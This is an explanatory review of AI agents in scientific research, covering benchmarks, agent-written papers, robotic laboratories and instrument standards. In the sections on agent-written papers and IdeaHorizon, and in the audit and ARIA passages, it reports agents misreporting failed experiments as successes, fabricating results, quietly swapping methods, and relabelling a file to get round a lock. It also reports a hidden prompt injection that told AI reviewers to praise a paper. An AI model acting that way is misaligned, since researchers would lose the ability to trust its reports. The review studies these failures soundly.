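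Requests from working scientists provide a more realistic test. *K-Bench* (2026) covers 1,602 runs on such requests by nine models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol used a tool for checking sources in 34% of its runs and Claude Opus 5 in 30%, but two other models never used it. Almost half of all runs ended without an output file. Some requests may need only a few lines of text, but runs without a file scored lower, averaging 5.26 compared with 6.68 for runs with one. The share of runs without a file was 17% for Claude Opus 5 and 75% for the worst model, so a laboratory's choice of model makes a large difference.

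### Machine-learning papers written by agents

In 2025 Sakana AI submitted three papers written by The AI Scientist to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. Only one scored high enough to be accepted. This showed that an AI-written paper could pass human review, but the workshop accepts about 70% of submissions.

Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe all four of their attempts in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*. Three failed while the AI agents were running or evaluating experiments. Six agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro handled ideas, hypotheses, plans and evaluation, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running mid-2025 models, wrote the experiments and the papers. The agents generated ideas from more than 135 published papers, and Trehan and Chopra chose four after asking the researchers who wrote the original papers for advice.

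In one failed project, an agent had to combine two methods that help a system plan ahead in a simulated world. Training hit time limits after only 1% of the steps. The agent replaced the method with a simpler standard one instead of fixing the problem, and described the change as in line with cutting-edge research. The code would have worked but no longer tested the original idea. Trehan and Chopra found this kind of drift from the original idea in all three failed projects. They also saw agents use outdated software libraries when told to find new ones, forget earlier settings, and declare success when an experiment had plainly failed.

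The fourth project produced a paper that was accepted by Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required an AI system as first author and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. The paper tested a way to detect prompts that get around a language model's safety training, and showed that the method had serious limitations. People approved the plan, edited the text in two rounds, and toned down overly optimistic claims. They also stopped most of the failed experiments, so the agents didn't have to recognise that a project was hopeless.

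Four projects are a small sample, but as in the shadow evaluations, the agents were better at running experiments than at choosing experiments that would answer the question.

Success can also depend on luck. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports four runs of Claude Opus 4.6 on each of six scientific machine-learning problems. Improvements that came from careful engineering were mostly stable from run to run. On one problem, however, progress depended on a new and less obvious way to formulate what the model should learn, and the agent found it in only two of the four runs. At that rate, a single run has an even chance of missing the insight, while at least one of four runs would find it about 94% of the time. A scientist who can recognise the best run might therefore be willing to pay for all four.

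*Research-Native by Construction* (2026), by the developer IdeaHorizon, cites an open-ended research benchmark in which 80% of agent runs produced fabricated or invalid experimental results. "Invalid" could cover honest mistakes, so the share of runs with invented data may be lower. IdeaHorizon also gives examples from its own projects. In one, the software refused to let an agent mark its manuscript as final, so the agent saved the file again with a label calling it final. In another, a rule required a numerical test for every hypothesis, so an agent working on a historical question with nothing to measure made up a test in which a gap of 20 years would count as a refutation. IdeaHorizon is promoting a platform designed to prevent such behaviour and reports no comparison with other systems, but the examples show how an agent can satisfy a rule without serving its purpose.

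### Do agents use the evidence they collect?

An agent can reach a correct answer through poor reasoning or a guess, and may then fail on the next problem. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, therefore looked at how agents reach their answers. They ran OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains. The newest of these models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025.

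Some tasks required the agent to carry out a known procedure, such as a molecular simulation, and others required it to work out something hidden, such as which ions were in a simulated solution, by adding reagents. With guidance, the best agents did almost perfectly on the procedures. But on the hardest versions of two of the tasks with a hidden answer, no agent reached 60%. When agents repeated these tasks, their chance of succeeding every time fell below 5% within four to six attempts.

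The researchers then classified the steps in a sample of runs as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, and recorded how the steps were connected.

| What happened in the run | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| It collected a result and carried on without using it | 68% |
| It stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it | 53% |
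| It revised a belief because evidence contradicted it | 26% |
| It tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

The 68% is the share of runs in which the agent left some evidence unused, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. It was highest, at 82%, on the procedural tasks, where agents did best, and lowest, at 60%, on tasks with a hidden answer. So unused evidence doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. An agent following a reliable procedure can often ignore an intermediate result and still reach the right answer, but an agent choosing between hypotheses can't.

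The classification also has weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did the labelling, was also one of the models tested. On 25 runs that people also labelled, its labels matched theirs 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than the people agreed with one another. That is reassuring, but 25 runs are a small check on a large set of labels.

Newer models have the same problem, at least in one setting. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), a November preprint, examines agents that experiment on an organism and then commit to a diagnosis. The agents usually found the evidence needed to settle the diagnosis, but often failed to act on it. To find out why, the researchers took records of 43 investigations, nearly all by Claude Opus 4.6, and cut each one off just before the diagnosis. They then showed seven models either a single experiment, an experiment with a hypothesis to defend or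 revise, or the whole record. Unlike a score for the final diagnosis, this method separates a failure to collect the evidence from a failure to interpret it.

### Better models or better scaffolds

Developers could try to fix these weaknesses by training better models or by building better scaffolds around them. Ríos-García and colleagues found that the model mattered far more than the scaffold. They gave each model separate questions about the knowledge and reasoning that the tasks required, and used the answers to predict how well it would do on the tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that their statistical model explained, the task and its difficulty for another 30.1%, and the choice of scaffold for 1.5%.

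They also tried giving agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. One or two steps were enough to improve results on the procedural tasks, but on the tasks with a hidden answer, agents improved only when they received almost the whole solution.

The study compared only two simple scaffolds, which differed mainly in how the model requested a tool, so it doesn't show that scaffolds are unimportant in general. But other results also suggest that the scaffold may matter little. Tsoukalas and colleagues took the nine Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus had solved and gave them to a basic agent with only a language model and the Lean compiler. It solved all nine, at a higher cost on the harder ones. This comparison slightly overstates the basic agent's performance, because nobody tested whether it would have found the nine among the 353. Both systems also used the compiler to reject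 bad proofs, and no improvement in the model would replace that part of the scaffold.

### A test with invented laws of nature

A model that has read most of the scientific literature may recall an answer rather than discover it. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, tried to rule this out by testing an AI agent on made-up science. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes five simulated worlds, for physics, chemistry, genetics, ecology and cause and effect. Each has about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth. The agent, Albert, has three to six instruments in each world and up to 24 hours to propose hypotheses, run experiments and submit a theory.

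Albert discovered some of the rules, more often with newer models. With Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found all the rules of the causal world but only two of the five in chemistry. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it found all five in chemistry and all but one in the causal world. In ecology, physics and genetics, it found no more than three of the five with either model. Scores rose considerably in the six months before June 2026, which is evidence against the view that language models can only repeat rules they have already seen.

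The scoring is generous, however, because each result is the best of three runs and Albert loses no marks for false rules. An agent that reports three true rules and two false ones gets the same score as an agent that reports only the three true ones. The first agent is worse for a laboratory, which would have to test all five rules to find out which are true.

Rowstron and Chadha also had to hide the logs of previous attempts, because some agents searched them for clues when they were visible. That is sensible in ordinary research, but it ruins a test of independent discovery. In a second task, Albert had to find the best mixture of 40 compounds, and extra abilities such as writing code or remembering strategies from earlier attempts helped surprisingly little. Some agents used code to run small, careful searches, while others built elaborate optimisers that ran out of time.

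### Which errors have newer models reduced?

Newer models complete more of the work and seem to make up results less often. In the shadow evaluations, the main agents caught every result that their subagents had invented or misreported, while 80% of runs in a benchmark cited by IdeaHorizon were fabricated or invalid, though the tasks were too different for an exact comparison. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* reports an audit of a larger sample of 2,944 recent runs, most of them with models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which flagged no attempt to leave the permitted workspace or reach the benchmark's answers. But IdeaHorizon's examples come from projects that ran until September 2026, which suggests that agents under pressure to finish may still find ways around the rules.

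Judgement shows less sign of improvement. In the shadow evaluations, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol both ran experiments that were too small. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the meaning of evidence it had collected. In *K-Bench*, even the models that checked sources most often did so in only about a third of their runs.

### Can AI reviewers catch the errors?

If AI reviewers could find these faults, agents could correct their own work before a person saw it, but the evidence so far is mixed. Three AI reviewers and one human reviewed the paper that Trehan and Chopra's agents completed. Two of the AI reviewers gave it a 4, as the human did, and raised similar concerns about its narrow scope and missing comparisons. The third gave it a 6, a strong accept, and identified no significant weaknesses. All four scores were favourable, so the example shows that AI reviewers can disagree about a paper, but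 not whether they can recognise a bad one.

AI judges are more reliable when they have an answer key. ARIA used models from two companies to compare each submitted theory with the hidden rules. The models' scores matched in every run, and people checked many of the results. Reviewing research is much harder because nobody knows the answer in advance. Ding and colleagues note that when the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent from 2023, had GPT-4 evaluate the results, it could not reliably tell correct ones from flawed ones. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but a newer model would still have to show that it can tell them apart.

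This limits what can be learned from the largest experiment on agent-written research. Agents produced 936 studies on the research website alphaXiv, far more than people could easily have reviewed, and AI judges scored them. The scores can help compare the studies with one another, but they can't establish how many are right unless experts check a sample and find the scores accurate.

People can also manipulate AI reviewers. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that a journal article told any AI reviewer to give it a good review, in tiny text hidden by matching the colour of a graph. The publisher has retracted the article. Human review isn't dependable either. An audit that Retraction Watch describes found that about one in 277 biomedical papers published in the first weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. These errors got through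 even though checking that a reference exists is among the easiest checks to make.

A finished paper also doesn't show whether an agent reported only its best result, or whether its supposedly new idea is already in the literature. Developers reported a method for checking whether results were new for only nine of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues examined. That count is approximate because a second reader often classified the systems differently on this point. For most of the systems, reviewers have to search the literature themselves.

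OpenAI's manuscripts have the same problem. The company disclosed roughly how many problems it had tried, which is more than many developers do. Sutherland wants it to also publish the thousands that the model failed to solve, because other mathematicians who see only the successes can't tell which kinds of problem the model is good at.

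## What have AI systems done in physical laboratories?

AI systems have designed tens of thousands of experiments that robots carried out. They have made one protein cheaper to produce, improved one chemical reaction, helped chemists find another, and stored a sentence in DNA and read it back. In all these projects, people set the goal or its limits and prepared the materials, and in some they also corrected the AI's plans. Most successes are searches for a better recipe, in which an instrument can quickly score each attempt. There is much less evidence that AI systems can work out why something happens.

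### How a closed loop works

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company with a robotic laboratory, worked together to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins by mixing DNA with lysate, the contents of broken-open cells. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes a cycle that ran six times.

1. OpenAI's GPT-5 proposes a plate of experiments. A plate is a plastic tray with 384 small wells, which has room for 78 mixtures in four wells each, plus standards and controls. The proposal is a file that lists the volume of each ingredient in each mixture.
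2. Software checks the file against rules about permitted ingredients, volumes and controls. The team had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as it needed, because some failed this check.
3. More software turns the design into instructions for the robots. Robotic arms and a track move the plate between machines that dispense liquids, keep the plate warm (usually for 20 hours) and measure how brightly each well glows.
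4. Software converts the glow into grams of protein per litre and returns the results to GPT-5, which analyses them and proposes the next plates.

The test protein is a green fluorescent protein from jellyfish, so its glow can be used as a measurement. The team chose it because it gives a fast, unambiguous signal, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. GPT-5 needed about an hour to analyse a batch and propose new experiments.

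An AI system can learn from a loop like this only if the measurements are precise enough. In the first round, GPT-5 noted that wells with the same mixture often gave very different results, with a standard deviation of more than 40% of the average. Ginkgo's staff diluted some ingredients and reformulated others so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and the typical standard deviation fell to 17%. Averaging four wells halves the random error, so the uncertainty in each mixture's score fell from about 20% to about 8.5%. Before the change, GPT-5 could easily have mistaken random error for a 15% improvement.

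Earlier closed loops searched much smaller spaces. Chemistry World's *Autonomous platform engineers enhanced proteins* describes one from Philip Romero's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which searched 1,352 possible enzymes made by combining 34 pieces of DNA. The best ones it chose withstood temperatures at least 12°C higher than the natural enzymes it started from. A language model can also suggest changing the search space. GPT-5 proposed more than 20 additional ingredients for the protein mixture, and Ginkgo's staff bought those that were commercially available.

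### A cheaper way to make one protein

The project tested over 36,000 mixtures in six months, including 29,527 in the six main rounds. The cheapest mixture made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 of the best published mixture, and made 27% more protein per litre. The published mixture came from the Stanford University laboratory of Michael Jewett, who told Scientific American that the new result was "a pretty big deal".

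Smith and colleagues calculated both costs from the same list of ingredient prices, but they took the benchmark's yield from the Stanford team's paper. Some of the difference in cost could therefore come from differences between the laboratories. Both costs include only the ingredients, not the robots or staff.

GPT-5 was responsible for only part of the saving. The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of mixture divided by the grams of protein it makes. The published figures imply that the cost per litre fell from $1,676 to about $1,283 while the yield rose from 2.4 to 3.04 grams, so the two changes contributed about equally. Most of the reduction in cost per litre came from using less lysate and DNA, which made up over 90% of the benchmark's cost. Ginkgo's standard procedure, not GPT-5, set those amounts for every well, at 25% lysate and 5 nanomolar DNA, compared with 30% and 8.7 nanomolar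 in the benchmark. GPT-5 found other ingredients that gave a high yield with less of both.

Halfway through, before the fourth round, Ginkgo's staff also switched to a different DNA design and improved the lysate. For that round, GPT-5 was given internet access, data-analysis software, more detailed measurements and the Stanford team's preprint. Performance then jumped, but because these changes came together, nobody can tell how much each contributed. There is some evidence that GPT-5 would have done well without the preprint, since it had already suggested several of the ingredients the Stanford recipe depended on, including ribose and cheaper building blocks for RNA.

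GPT-5 made few errors that reached the robots. Smith and colleagues found fundamental flaws in only two of the 480 plates. In one, GPT-5 included so many ingredients that the volume of water came out negative, and the technicians ran the plate anyway with slightly overfilled wells. In the other, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in every well. This failure rate of less than 1% applies to GPT-5 and the checking software together, because the software had already rejected many designs.

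The team also tried using another language model, instructed to act as a senior scientist, to pick the best designs. Its scores had no clear relationship to the physical measurements.

The recipe does not work equally well for other proteins. When the team tried one of its best mixtures on 12 of them, six reached levels visible in a standard gel test, and a more sensitive test detected nine. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says that the improvement applies to one protein and one production system, and that the laboratory work still needed experienced operators. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' procedures and loaded and unloaded the materials. Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) reports that the paper had not been peer reviewed by June 2026, and that Ginkgo's founders still think people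 have to supply the questions and constraints.

### DNA experiments from a typed request

AutoDNA, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in *Nature* in November 2026, automates some of the work that Ginkgo's staff still did themselves. A user types a request, and AI agents search the literature, write a procedure, check which chemicals are available, write code for the instruments and run it.

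*An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, explains how the agents control unfamiliar machines. One agent converts an instrument's documentation into a short list of operations, each described in plain language. For a machine that heats and cools samples, the operations are setting a temperature and starting a run. When the researchers withheld these descriptions, the agent wrote only general outlines that no machine could run. With the descriptions, it wrote working code for a test that detects particular DNA sequences. It also added a step to close the tubes before heating, which the request hadn't mentioned, and detected that it had left out the transfer of a chemical. The automated test and a manual one identified the same positives among eight samples.

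AutoDNA can also improve a procedure. In one experiment, it had to build DNA strands one letter at a time, first maximizing yield and then speed. The agents tried a different washing liquid, then a detergent, then higher concentrations of several ingredients, and the yield per letter rose from 93% to 98%. When they shortened the reaction, the yield fell slightly and they stopped. A separate measurement put the final yield at 97.7% per letter, comparable to what human experts had published. At that rate, only 83% of strands are complete after eight letters (0.977^8 ≈ 0.83).

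The longest demonstration stored a 46-byte sentence in 78 short strands of DNA and read it back without error. The 2025 version used 25 instruments and took 9,365 steps over almost seven days. *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (中村, 2026) reports 11,382 operations for the version in *Nature*. People still refilled the chemicals and maintained the machines.

Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) reports two further results from the *Nature* paper. AutoDNA ran several procedures together 3.2 times faster, and it confirmed a cancer mutation that doctors had already detected in a clinic. Milad Abolhasani, a chemical engineer at North Carolina State University who was not involved, called its autonomy remarkable. These are impressive tests of execution, but the researchers knew in advance what success would look like in each. The tests show that agents can run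 a long and varied laboratory procedure, which earlier closed loops mostly couldn't, but not that agents can discover something unexpected about DNA.

### When 384 experiments share one mistake

Molecule.one, a Polish start-up, has a robotic chemistry laboratory controlled by an AI system called Maria. In 2026 the company worked with OpenAI and then with Google DeepMind. In both projects, a language model had to come up with the research idea as well as the experiments.

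In an OpenAI project that began in March, GPT-5.4 generated and ranked thousands of proposals for improving important reactions, and chemists chose four of the top-ranked ones. The most promising concerned Chan–Lam coupling, which drug chemists often use to join carbon and nitrogen atoms but which works badly for one important family of molecules. GPT-5.4 suggested adding a mild oxidant called TEMPO. Maria ran 10,080 reactions over two rounds, and the average yield under the best conditions rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) reports that chemists then repeated 14 combinations by hand at a larger scale, and 11 of them improved.

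This check matters because reactions in tiny volumes can behave differently from those in ordinary glassware. Three of the 14 did not improve. Of the other three proposals, experiments supported two and disproved one. In R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*, Molecule.one's chief executive, Piotr Byrski, described who did what. GPT-5.4 supplied the topic and the hypothesis, and proposed the second round after analysing the first. Scientists wrote the prompts, approved and corrected the experiments, and wrote the paper. One of their corrections removed a solvent that might have reacted with some of the oxidants.

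The project with Google DeepMind started on 2 October 2026 and used the model Gemini 4 Argon. Within three days, the system proposed a new reaction that would remove a nitrogen atom from a molecule and join two common building blocks through their carbon atoms in one container. According to Псковская лента новостей's *ИИ и роботизированная лаборатория за месяц открыли новую химическую реакцию*, Maria then planned 384 experiments in half an hour, and chemists adjusted the plan before the robots ran it.

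Almost none of the 384 experiments worked, because nearly all contained the same two incompatible ingredients, according to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, which relays a report by TechCrunch. Neither the AI nor the chemists had noticed the problem beforehand, and the chemists diagnosed it afterwards. One of the AI's experiments had left out one of the two ingredients, and it succeeded. The chemists and the AI built a new series around it, in which 37 of 96 attempts worked, followed by six of seven in the final round.

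The 384 experiments produced far less information than one would expect from so many. They varied the starting compounds but shared one assumption, and an error in it spoiled nearly all of them. Robots reduce the labour needed for large batches, which makes it tempting to run hundreds of experiments at once. A small pilot batch with different ingredients would probably have exposed the problem sooner.

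The month's work produced 52 compounds. Inc. Russia reports that 39 of them had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues, so they may be useful additions for drug chemists, though they are not necessarily new to science. Nobody has yet tested whether the reaction is valuable to industry. According to the preprint, which had not been peer reviewed, the AI misinterpreted some of the papers it cited.

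### Testing explanations in yeast

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have tried to build a system that forms hypotheses about biology, tests them in experiments and uses the results to form new ones. The system studies yeast and uses formal logic, as did Adam, an earlier robot scientist from the work's senior author, Ross King. In the new system, a language model also helps design the experiments and translate them into instructions for machines.

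The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* describes how researchers assembled about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast and used software to search them for logical rules. The software combined these rules with chemical measurements from cells to produce 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids. A typical hypothesis is that extra arginine will help yeast survive exposure to lithium.

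The researchers tested only a small part of this list, choosing hypotheses about five of the 16 amino acids. Robots grew yeast with an amino acid, with a harmful chemical, and with both. Several predictions failed, including that arginine would protect yeast against lithium and that glutamate would protect it against formic acid. Generating hypotheses was much easier than testing them, since a computer can combine facts in seconds and yeast takes many hours to grow.

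The second failure led to the most interesting result. The system searched the chemical measurements from that experiment for substances that might explain resistance to formic acid, and ranked aminoadipate highly. In a new experiment, yeast exposed to formic acid grew about 7% better for each additional millimole of aminoadipate per litre. The researchers believe they are the first to show this. The finding is modest and concerns one microbe, but the loop did more than adjust a recipe, because a failed prediction led to a different hypothesis that then passed a test.

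The experiment doesn't establish how aminoadipate protects the yeast. In a related test, glutamate made yeast more sensitive to another chemical, but the predicted buildup of glutamate inside the cells didn't occur, so another substance may have been responsible. People also set the scope and safety limits, moved plates between workstations and restocked supplies.

The system keeps its negative results in a database, which has already saved it from repeating a test. When it proposed that proline would protect yeast from formic acid, the database already contained results that contradicted the idea, from an earlier experiment that had used proline as a control.

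### Hypotheses that people test in cells

Robin and Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, both described in *Nature* in May 2026, leave the physical experiments entirely to people. This makes them slower than a robotic loop, but they can propose any experiment that a biologist knows how to do.

Robin and Co-Scientist both suggested new uses for existing drugs, and some worked in cells. Ripasudil, Robin's candidate for dry macular degeneration, made cultured retinal cells engulf more beads. Co-Scientist proposed drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and several inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish.

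These tests confirm that the drugs had the predicted effect on those cells, but they can't show that patients would benefit. A drug also has to reach the right tissue at a dose the body can tolerate, and a substance that harms cancer cells in a dish may also harm healthy cells. Macular degeneration develops over many years, and researchers are uncertain whether making retinal cells engulf more material would slow it. Most drug candidates that look promising in cells never become treatments. The AI systems may have chosen better candidates than people would have, but to find out, researchers would have to follow many suggestions from each through the same later tests.

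### Did the A-Lab make new materials?

In all these projects, the loop relies on a measurement that people trust. The measurement is harder to interpret at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Robots there mix powders, bake them in furnaces and scan the products with X-rays. An AI agent then interprets the results and proposes the next attempt.

In 2023 the A-Lab's researchers reported in *Nature* that the lab had made dozens of new materials in days without human help. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials the robots had produced were really new and whether the data supported the claims, and the paper later received a correction, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*.

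This kind of error is easy to make with X-ray diffraction, the technique the A-Lab uses. X-rays scatter from a powdered crystal at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, and software compares the pattern of peaks with the patterns expected for known or predicted materials. But different materials can have similar patterns. For example, a predicted new compound in which two metals alternate in a regular order may produce almost the same peaks as a well-known compound in which the same metals are scattered at random over the same positions. The powder may also contain several compounds whose peaks overlap. A good match is therefore evidence for the predicted material, but someone has to rule out the alternatives before calling the material new.

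Repeating the measurement would not solve this, because software that misidentifies a powder will probably misidentify the next sample of it in the same way. Extra wells helped Ginkgo because the errors there were largely random and tended to cancel. In a closed loop the mistake also affects later decisions, because the system records a success and moves on to another target. A laboratory could reduce the risk by having a specialist check some of the successes with a different technique, and by treating any claim of novelty as unproven until it has been checked this way.

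The A-Lab also still depends on people for more ordinary problems. When a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out at night, the robots stop and alert a graduate student, who can check the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the fault remotely. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the laboratory, nevertheless values its speed, partly because researchers who get answers quickly stay engaged and ask different questions.

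### Which experiments suit a closed loop?

The successful projects had a narrow goal, which gave the system something definite to improve. They allowed many trials of the same kind, so the system could learn despite noise, and they measured each result quickly enough for the system to use what it learned while the project was still running. But the measurement that guides each search doesn't answer every question about the results.

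| Project | Measurement that guided the work | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Ginkgo | Glow of one protein | Whether the recipe suits other proteins |
| AutoDNA's synthesis experiment | Yield for each added DNA letter | Whether the agents can find anything beyond a better procedure |
| Molecule.one's reactions | Amount of product | How the reaction works, and whether industry can use it |
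| Chalmers | Growth and chemistry of yeast | Which mechanism protects the cells |
| A-Lab | X-ray pattern | Whether the material is new |

Much of science lacks at least one of the three features. Studies of ageing and chronic disease are slow. OpenAI and Ginkgo needed six rounds to get their result. If each round followed mice for two years, six successive rounds would take 12 years, however quickly an AI system analysed the data. Robots could handle more mice at once, but each round would still take two years. Clinical trials are slower still, and researchers can't expose patients to thousands of arbitrary variations to see which works best. Ecologists often can't replicate the forest or lake they study, and astronomers can't repeat a supernova.

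Other experiments are quick but hard for robots. Nature's *Automated robot scientists spark debate over the future of lab work* reports that current systems struggle with tasks that need dexterity, which would include operating on a small animal or dissecting tissue. Some researchers quoted there also doubt that the systems are useful when there is no clear measure of progress. This is true of much exploratory research, such as when a biologist looks at cells under a microscope without knowing what would count as interesting.

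Researchers can sometimes replace a slow or vague goal with a quick measurement. The Robin project, for example, used cells' uptake of beads in a dish as a proxy for the course of an eye disease. A robotic loop could run thousands of trials to improve the result on such a measurement, but if the measurement is a poor guide to the disease, the drugs it finds may increase bead uptake without treating the disease.

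## What must be connected before AI can run experiments routinely?

The AI systems described so far mostly worked in laboratories that specialists had already automated. In a typical research laboratory, the instruments come from several manufacturers, each instrument has its own software, and people carry samples and data between them. In early trials, new standards have made such instruments much quicker to connect. The standards do less to replace what experienced staff know about liquids, plates and cells, and a laboratory still has to arrange maintenance, access to data and approval for the work.

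### One instruction, from request to record

Suppose a scientist types "measure the protein in these samples". A common method is the BCA assay, in which a reagent turns a deeper purple the more protein is present. A plate reader measures how much light each well absorbs, and the protein in each sample is estimated by comparison with wells containing known amounts. To automate the assay, a laboratory also needs a pipetting robot, called a liquid handler, and a robotic arm to move the plate between machines.

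The request leaves out how many times to repeat each measurement and how far to dilute the samples, which matters because the colour no longer reliably indicates the amount of protein when a sample contains too much. A written protocol would specify both, but it might still contain phrases like "mix gently", when a robot needs a speed and a number of strokes. Even an exact centrifuge speed can be ambiguous, because the force at a given speed is proportional to the rotor's radius. At 15,000 revolutions per minute, a sample 10 cm from the axis experiences 25% more force than one 8 cm from it.

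Software then has to turn the protocol into commands that each machine accepts. *Model Hardware Standard*, an article from the software firm noze, describes three instruments at Carnegie Mellon University whose interfaces had almost nothing in common. The robotic arm was controlled through job files in a folder, the liquid handler through Windows scripts, and the plate reader only through on-screen menus.

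The samples also have to fit the machines. NIST, the US standards institute, describes a proposed standard for sample holders. It is needed because one instrument may accept only thin films while another also takes powders, and some holders can't be heated. Well plates have more uniform shapes, but if the robot arm puts one down back to front, it may still fit in the reader, which then records the last well's result as the first well's.

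A machine can also complete its commands without doing the job. Bubbles in a protein solution change the volume that the pipette draws up, interfere with the sensors that detect the liquid's surface, and distort the reader's measurement, but the reader still returns a number.

That number is one of a grid of light readings. To convert the grid into results, software needs a record of which sample was in each well, how much it was diluted, and which wells held the known amounts. If the file omits a tenfold dilution, the result will be ten times too low but may look normal.

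Anyone who later doubts a result will need a record of what happened. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) describes a system in which the agent and the scientist write in the same laboratory notebook. Riddle (2026) reports in *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* that a model already writes some notebook entries at Ginkgo. But a model's summary can leave out a failed attempt. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) call for records that nobody can overwrite and that link each high-level instruction to the commands the machines received.

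### Why instruments are hard to connect

Laboratories have usually solved the command problem by writing custom software for each combination of instruments. This can take weeks for a complicated experiment, says Arco Bast, a postdoctoral scientist at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia Research Campus (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D*). Connecting every pair of n instruments takes n(n − 1)/2 links, or 15 for six instruments and 190 for 20. With a common interface, each instrument needs only one link. Few laboratories need to connect every pair, but its advantage still grows with each new machine.

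SiLA 2, a common interface for lab instruments from the consortium Standardisation in Lab Automation, has existed since 2018. An instrument's SiLA driver lists the commands the instrument accepts and the values it reports, in a fixed format that other programs can use. Factories have a similar standard, OPC UA. Developers still maintain software for both.

A standard helps only when someone has written a driver for the instrument, and many laboratories have had to work without one. According to R&D World, one researcher in industrial biotechnology saw teams lose months to fragile one-off integrations during his doctorate. UniteLabs, the company behind that account, now connects more than 100 kinds of instrument and charges by the device. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) says that setting up an experiment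 can be "surprisingly slow" even in a laboratory that already has robots. The national laboratory built an agent, AutoLabs, to translate scientists' goals into the language its robots use.

SiLA 2 also predates language-model agents. Its descriptions let one program call another, but an agent that has never used a robotic arm may also need to know how heavy the arm is and what it could hit.

### Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard

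On 27 August 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), which began as a collaboration with Janelia. Anthropic describes a driver with a few simple commands, such as "read" to get a temperature and "write" to set one. Users add plain-language notes with information that might otherwise be in a paper manual or a technician's memory. The driver uses these notes to produce a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust, and which safety limits the driver will enforce. If a heater's limit is 60°C and an agent requests 90°C, the driver should refuse, whatever the agent's reason.

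An agent can send commands through the Model Context Protocol (Anthropic's earlier standard for connecting models to software), a command line or code. Code matters most for routine work because a language model is too slow to reason between machine movements. In one test, Claude adjusted a laser, used a camera to check how the beam had moved, and repeated this until it could write a script that aligned the laser in a single command. The script then ran without the model. People can read and test a fixed script before they rely on it, which is much harder with an agent that may act differently each time.

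The most detailed pilot, at the quantum computer company QuEra, follows this pattern. QuEra uses lasers that have to hold an extremely precise frequency. According to noze, four specialists had spent several months on a script to recover the frequency after a disturbance, and it worked 58% of the time. With MHS, four instances of Claude took turns to propose a change, write it into the script, run it on the real laser and study the log. They repeated this hundreds of times overnight. The new script read the instruments and adjusted only the controls that mattered, instead of following a fixed sequence of steps as the original had.

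| Pilot | Before | With MHS |
|---|---|---|
| QuEra: recovering a laser's frequency | 58% success, about 150 seconds per attempt | 99.3% success, mostly within seconds |
| Carnegie Mellon: connecting the instruments for a drug-dose experiment | Several weeks for a typical vendor's set-up | About eight hours, after which experiments ran about three times faster |
| Janelia: adding a camera to a microscope | Several days | Minutes |

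QuEra's 99.3% figure means that a script Claude wrote recovered in 695 of 700 trials with deliberate disturbances. This is enough for 95% confidence that the script works at least 98.5% of the time on disturbances of that kind. No agent took part in those trials, so the figure measures the reliability of the script, not of Claude as an operator.

The Carnegie Mellon pilot tested an agent during an experiment. The first plate used too high a top concentration, so the readings saturated and the curve fitted poorly. The agent discarded the plate, halved the top concentration and ran a new one. The researchers also created six faults in advance, including a missing plate, a rotated plate and an active emergency stop, and the system blocked all six before anything moved. These results are encouraging, but blocking six faults out of six is compatible with a true blocking rate as low as about 60%,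 and the researchers chose faults they had already thought of.

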